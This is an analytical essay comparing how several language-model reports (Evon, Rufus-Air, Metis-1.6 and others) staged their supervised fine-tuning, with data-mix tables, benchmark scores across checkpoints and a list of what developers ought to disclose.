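### Evon: a recipe with its failed runs

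*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues, 2026) describes Gnani.AI's Evon v3.3, a 32-billion-parameter model for English and eight Indian languages. The team took the pretrained version of Nemotron 3 Nano, extended its vocabulary, continued pretraining for about 1.27 trillion tokens, and then ran SFT and RL. SFT used three collections of data in turn. The table gives approximate shares of samples.

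| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Rebuilt set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples | 12.5 million | 14.7 million | 15.2 million |
| Mathematics | 29% | 28% | 15% |
| Code | 24% | 29% | 13% |
| Science and reasoning | 17% | 19% | 9% |
| Instruction following and chat | 28% | 15% | 19% |
| Agent tasks, tool use and software engineering | 2% | 9% | 12% |
| Indian-language dialogue | None | None | 8% |
| Other groups without a subject label | None | None | 23% |

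The share of mathematics, code and science rose from 70% to 76% and then fell to 37%, although the unlabelled data in the rebuilt set may contain more of these subjects. The recipe therefore follows neither Motif's order nor Tencent's.

The team also did not plan all of it. After phase 2 it began another stage, found an error in its data split, discarded the result and rebuilt the collection. Evon is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks, and late in the first pass of the rebuilt stage, the measure of how evenly it spread the tokens got worse. The team went back to update 2,000 and started the second pass from there. RL began from update 2,400 of that second pass.

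The ancestry shows that errors and repairs helped determine the number of stages and their contents, although a reader who saw only the three retained collections would reasonably take them for a designed curriculum. Other published recipes may have a similar history, in which case the order of their stages is weaker evidence of what their developers believe works best. This record is also incomplete, because the team's table of computing costs excludes discarded runs.

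According to the training log, the team also fed the model blocks of data one after another within each stage instead of shuffling everything. The rebuilt set had 15 blocks. A full second pass would have taken 2,752 updates, so a model taken at update 2,400 missed the last eighth of the data. If the first pass had the same order and a similar length, the model never trained on that data, because the team had also stopped that pass early. Readers would need to know which subjects came last to judge whether this matters.

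Raj and colleagues are unusually careful in reporting how much the model trained on. Up to the chosen checkpoint, Evon's second and last pass covered 80.5 billion tokens, but only about 18% of them, or 15 billion, were answer tokens that counted in the loss. The percentage is a rough estimate from four of the 702,824 packed sequences. Amazon's SFT data for Rufus-Air has 44.5 billion tokens, of which 27 billion count in the loss. Compared with one pass over Amazon's data, Evon's last pass is almost twice as large in total tokens but about half as large in tokens that count in the loss. Most reports give only one number for the size of a stage, often without stating what it measures.

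The team tested Evon on 35 benchmarks after the last SFT pass and again after RL.

| Benchmark | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval, prompt-level strict | 66.4 | 82.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 38.2 | 65.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 72.9 | 74.4 |
| MATH-500 | 48.8 | 84.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | 51.4 | 61.3 |

In the first column, the model solved 73% of the AIME problems but only 49% of the much easier MATH-500, because it often failed to put its final answer in the required box. On the full set of 5,000 MATH problems, the SFT model boxed its answer only 2,911 times, while the RL model did so 4,612 times. Among boxed answers, accuracy rose only from 86.4% to 92.2%. The team calculates that more frequent boxing accounts for more than 80% of the gain on MATH. A score from the end of a stage can therefore badly understate a model's ability, and readers can't detect this unless the developer also reports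 how often answers were in the required format.

On a reading test in Indian languages, the model answered 8.7% of the questions in English before RL and 91.7% after it. No reward depended on answering in the language of the question. Because the team had tested the model before RL as well as after, it could attribute the change to RL rather than SFT.

Nobody can do the same for the three SFT collections. Raj and colleagues publish training curves for each collection but no benchmark scores from between the stages, and they warn against comparing loss levels across stages with different data. Gnani.AI does not plan to release the intermediate checkpoints, so outsiders can't run the benchmarks themselves.

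### Rufus-Air: scores for every checkpoint

In *Rufus-Air*, Amazon's team starts from the open 106-billion-parameter base model GLM-4.5-Air-Base and runs one stage of SFT followed by seven stages of RL. The SFT data has 9 million samples. The team reports each subject's share of both samples and answer tokens, so it is clear which share each percentage refers to. Mathematics is 12.7% of the samples and 29.4% of the tokens, and general tool use is 39.6% of the samples and 14.2% of the tokens.

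Amazon's team tested a checkpoint every 100 updates during SFT. The training loss fell in steps, from 0.42 at the end of the first pass to 0.38 and then 0.34 in the next two, but scores on AIME, GPQA, IFEval and IFBench (a harder test of instruction following) levelled off within the first pass. The team therefore started RL from the checkpoint at update 3,799, about 1.6 passes into a three-pass schedule. Someone who copied the "three epochs" from the list of settings would train a model for nearly twice as many updates as Amazon's chosen checkpoint received.

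Ren and colleagues' models kept improving over eight passes, but they were trained on far less data. With 9 million examples, extra passes seem to add little, though they did no visible harm.

The Rufus-Air checkpoint scored 88.3 on IFEval and 90.8 on AIME 2025 before any RL. The official GLM-4.5-Air, which its developer had trained further with RL, scored 83.0 and 84.2 on those tests but did better on GPQA, with 73.9 against 68.2. A single mixed stage can evidently produce both strong instruction following and strong mathematics. Amazon did not run a staged version, so it is unknown whether two stages would have done better.

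The team's summary table has one row for each checkpoint, which sounds like a complete record of gains and losses. But a row mostly covers the benchmarks that its stage was meant to improve. GPQA, for example, goes from 68.2 after SFT to 73.5 after RL on reasoning, and the next entry is 75.6 for the finished model. The tables for individual stages tell a less tidy story:

| Checkpoint | GPQA Diamond |
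|---|---|
| After SFT | 68.2 |
| After RL on reasoning | 73.5 |
| After RL on code | 67.9 |
| After RL on instruction following | 71.1 in one table, 73.4 in another |
| After RL on general tool use | 76.4 |
| Finished model | 75.6 |

RL on code may have erased the entire gain from RL on reasoning, and later stages may have recovered it. Most of the change in scores may instead be noise, which is quite plausible because the same checkpoint has two different reported scores. Repeated AIME tests of the SFT checkpoint also differed by 4.6 points. The team acknowledges that it didn't track a single set of benchmarks across every stage, and it says its order of stages worked but doesn't claim it was the best.

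### Metis-1.6: the same tests after both SFT stages

A much smaller project provides the missing results, from the same tests run before and after a second SFT stage. For *Think Twice* (2026), Vollmer worked alone to build two models, Logos (10.2 billion parameters) and Praxis (2.9 billion). Both were trained first on 120 billion tokens of long reasoning traces in mathematics, science and code, then on 80 billion tokens covering every subject, including instruction following and tool calling. The scores here are for answers with a reasoning trace.

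| Benchmark | Logos, after stage 1 | Logos, after stage 2 | Praxis, after stage 1 | Praxis, after stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 32.8 | 71.1 | 22.2 | 64.6 |
| BFCL v4, tool calling | 12.4 | 58.6 | 14.4 | 52.4 |
| AIME 2025 and 2026 | 59.6 | 60.0 | 27.1 | 25.0 |
| HMMT February 2026, competition mathematics | 42.6 | 39.4 | 17.1 | 24.2 |
| GPQA Diamond | 50.8 | 52.0 | 31.6 | 27.8 |

In both models, the general stage roughly doubled or tripled the instruction-following score and quadrupled the tool-calling score. Some reasoning scores rose and others fell, by amounts that a few questions could explain, since HMMT has only 33 problems. Siri saw the same pattern in the small reproduction of SmolLM3, so this evidence for a reasoning-first recipe now comes from three models in two unrelated projects.

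The evidence on mathematics is weaker because Vollmer screened the training data for leaked test problems using a list that predates the AIME and HMMT problems used here. Both models scored well below comparable models on IFEval even after stage 2, so this order of stages did not produce strong instruction following.

Vollmer also documents mistakes. The pretraining configuration named one optimizer, but the training program never read that setting and built a different one. A second fault caused yet another optimizer to update every attention matrix. Neither problem was visible in the loss curve, and an audit of the code and checkpoints found them. Any other developer who copies settings from a configuration file into a report could unknowingly make the same error.

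Another mistake concerned direct answers, which Vollmer, like Tencent, made by deleting reasoning traces. Vollmer later found that many of the remaining answers relied on the deleted working. Vollmer blames this for Logos's weak direct-answer mode after stage 1, when it scored 21.8 on IFEval without a trace and 32.8 with one. But Vollmer did no comparison run without these examples, and after stage 2 the gap was only about one point.

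### Eight reports side by side

The next table compares what the developers published about their SFT. It lists a learning rate or number of passes only where the developer gives one.

| Model | Order of data | Size and settings | Starting checkpoint | Replay | Scores after each SFT stage | Single-stage baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motif-2 | General, reasoning, then a pruned stage 2 | Stage 1: 28 million samples, rate 2 × 10⁻⁵ | Previous stage | Share not stated | Last stage only | None |
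| Youtu-LLM | Reasoning, then general | No figures | Previous stage | Stage 1 data, share of the mix not stated | None, only the finished model | None |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning, then a mix | Thousands of samples, then 804,745; two to three passes each, 5 × 10⁻⁵ falling to 5 × 10⁻⁶ | Base model both times | None, since stage 2 restarts | Yes | None |
| Nemotron Nano 2 | All subjects, tool calling, then long inputs | Stage 1: 11.5 million samples, 80 billion tokens | Previous stage | A subsample in stage 2, no figure | None, only the finished model | None |
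| Nemotron-Cascade | Mixed both times, harder and longer in stage 2 | About 8.5 million, then 9 million samples; one pass each | Previous stage | All general data, 44% of stage 2 | Last stage only | None |
| Evon | Reasoning share rises, then falls | 12.5, 14.7 and 15.2 million samples; rate 5 × 10⁻⁷ in the last pass | Previous stage; last pass from the middle of the one before | Overlap not stated | Last stage only | None |
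| Rufus-Air | All mixed | 9 million samples, 1.6 of three passes used, 5 × 10⁻⁵ falling towards 5 × 10⁻⁶ | Base model | Not applicable | Yes | It is a single stage |
| Metis-1.6 Logos | Reasoning, then all subjects | 120 billion tokens in 8,182 updates, then 80 billion in 2,735 | Previous stage | Share not stated | Yes | None |

All eight teams describe the order of their data, but only Vollmer gives scores for the same weights before and after a second SFT stage. DeepSeek restarted from the base model, and Amazon had only one stage. None of the seven teams that used several stages trained a single-stage model on the same data.

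Access to the data also varies. Amazon took all its data from 17 public datasets and lists the models that wrote many of the answers. *Nemotron 3 Nano* came with most of its training data and the SFT code, and Raj and colleagues drew most of their English examples from NVIDIA's public collections. Motif Technologies combined public and proprietary data for its first stage. For the later reasoning version, the company names three of the open datasets it used: NVIDIA's post-training dataset, OpenReasoningDataset and Mixture-of-Thoughts. *Youtu-LLM* was also trained partly on proprietary data.

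Public data lets others check details that a report leaves out. Vollmer examined a public set of 9.3 million examples used for Metis and found that 74% of the answers came from models of early 2025, such as DeepSeek-R1-0528 and QwQ-32B. Vollmer attributes a bad habit to two of these teachers, whose reasoning traces recheck an answer four to seven times after reaching it. Readers would want to know which teachers every recipe used, given how much the choice of teacher changed Motif's programming score. But the files don't include the training schedule, so an outsider who wants to repeat a staged run also needs the proportions and order in which the developer used the data.

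Larger developers can report even less. Alibaba and Google do not disclose the total number of training tokens for Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, according to Vollmer's comparison of small open models.

### One missing number

A single omission can make a result hard to interpret, as with Metis. AIME scores for Logos stayed at 60 through stage 2, which covered "every domain" and so presumably included more reasoning data, but Vollmer doesn't state how much. Open conversation is the only part of stage 2 whose size the account gives, at 15 million of the 80 billion tokens.

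If reasoning made up 10% of stage 2, the model would have trained on 72 billion tokens of other material and only 8 billion tokens of reasoning, one fifteenth of the amount in stage 1. Keeping its score would then be good evidence that a little replay is enough to preserve the skill, as it was for Dong and colleagues.

Now suppose reasoning made up 60% of the stage 2 data. Stage 2 would have added 48 billion tokens of reasoning to the 120 billion from stage 1 and gained less than half a point on AIME. That would suggest that the model had stopped learning from such data, or that the general data was cancelling out the gains. A developer might then cut stage 1 short or mix everything from the start, whereas in the earlier case they would replay a small amount of reasoning data. The published scores fit both cases.

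### What an outsider would need

Four items would settle most of the open questions about a staged recipe:

1. **Scores** on one fixed set of tests, from the starting checkpoint and the end of every stage, with the share of answers that were unfinished or that the test could not read.
2. **Token counts** for each kind of data in each stage, counting only answer tokens and showing how many repeat an earlier stage.
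3. **Settings that actually ran**, meaning the learning rate, batch size and number of updates, and the exact checkpoint from which each stage started.
4. **A single-stage run** on the same data with the same number of updates.

The first three take little effort to report. A developer already has the counts and settings, and testing a checkpoint takes little compute compared with training it. Releasing the intermediate checkpoints would be almost as useful as reporting the scores, since others could then run the tests.

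The baseline takes the most compute. It may add little to the total for a company that pretrains its own model, but Gnani.AI started from NVIDIA's weights, and SFT took about 17,200 of the 53,000 GPU-hours recorded for its released model. A second SFT run of the same size would have raised that total by about a third. For Metis, a second run would have added 200 billion tokens to just over a trillion. Amazon's SFT run occupied 64 machines for 13 days and was the largest expense among the stages the team could account for.

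A developer could still run a smaller test, training on a tenth of the data once in stages and once mixed, then repeating both runs with a different random seed to see how much the results vary by chance. The result might not hold at full scale, but it would compare the two schedules with everything else equal.
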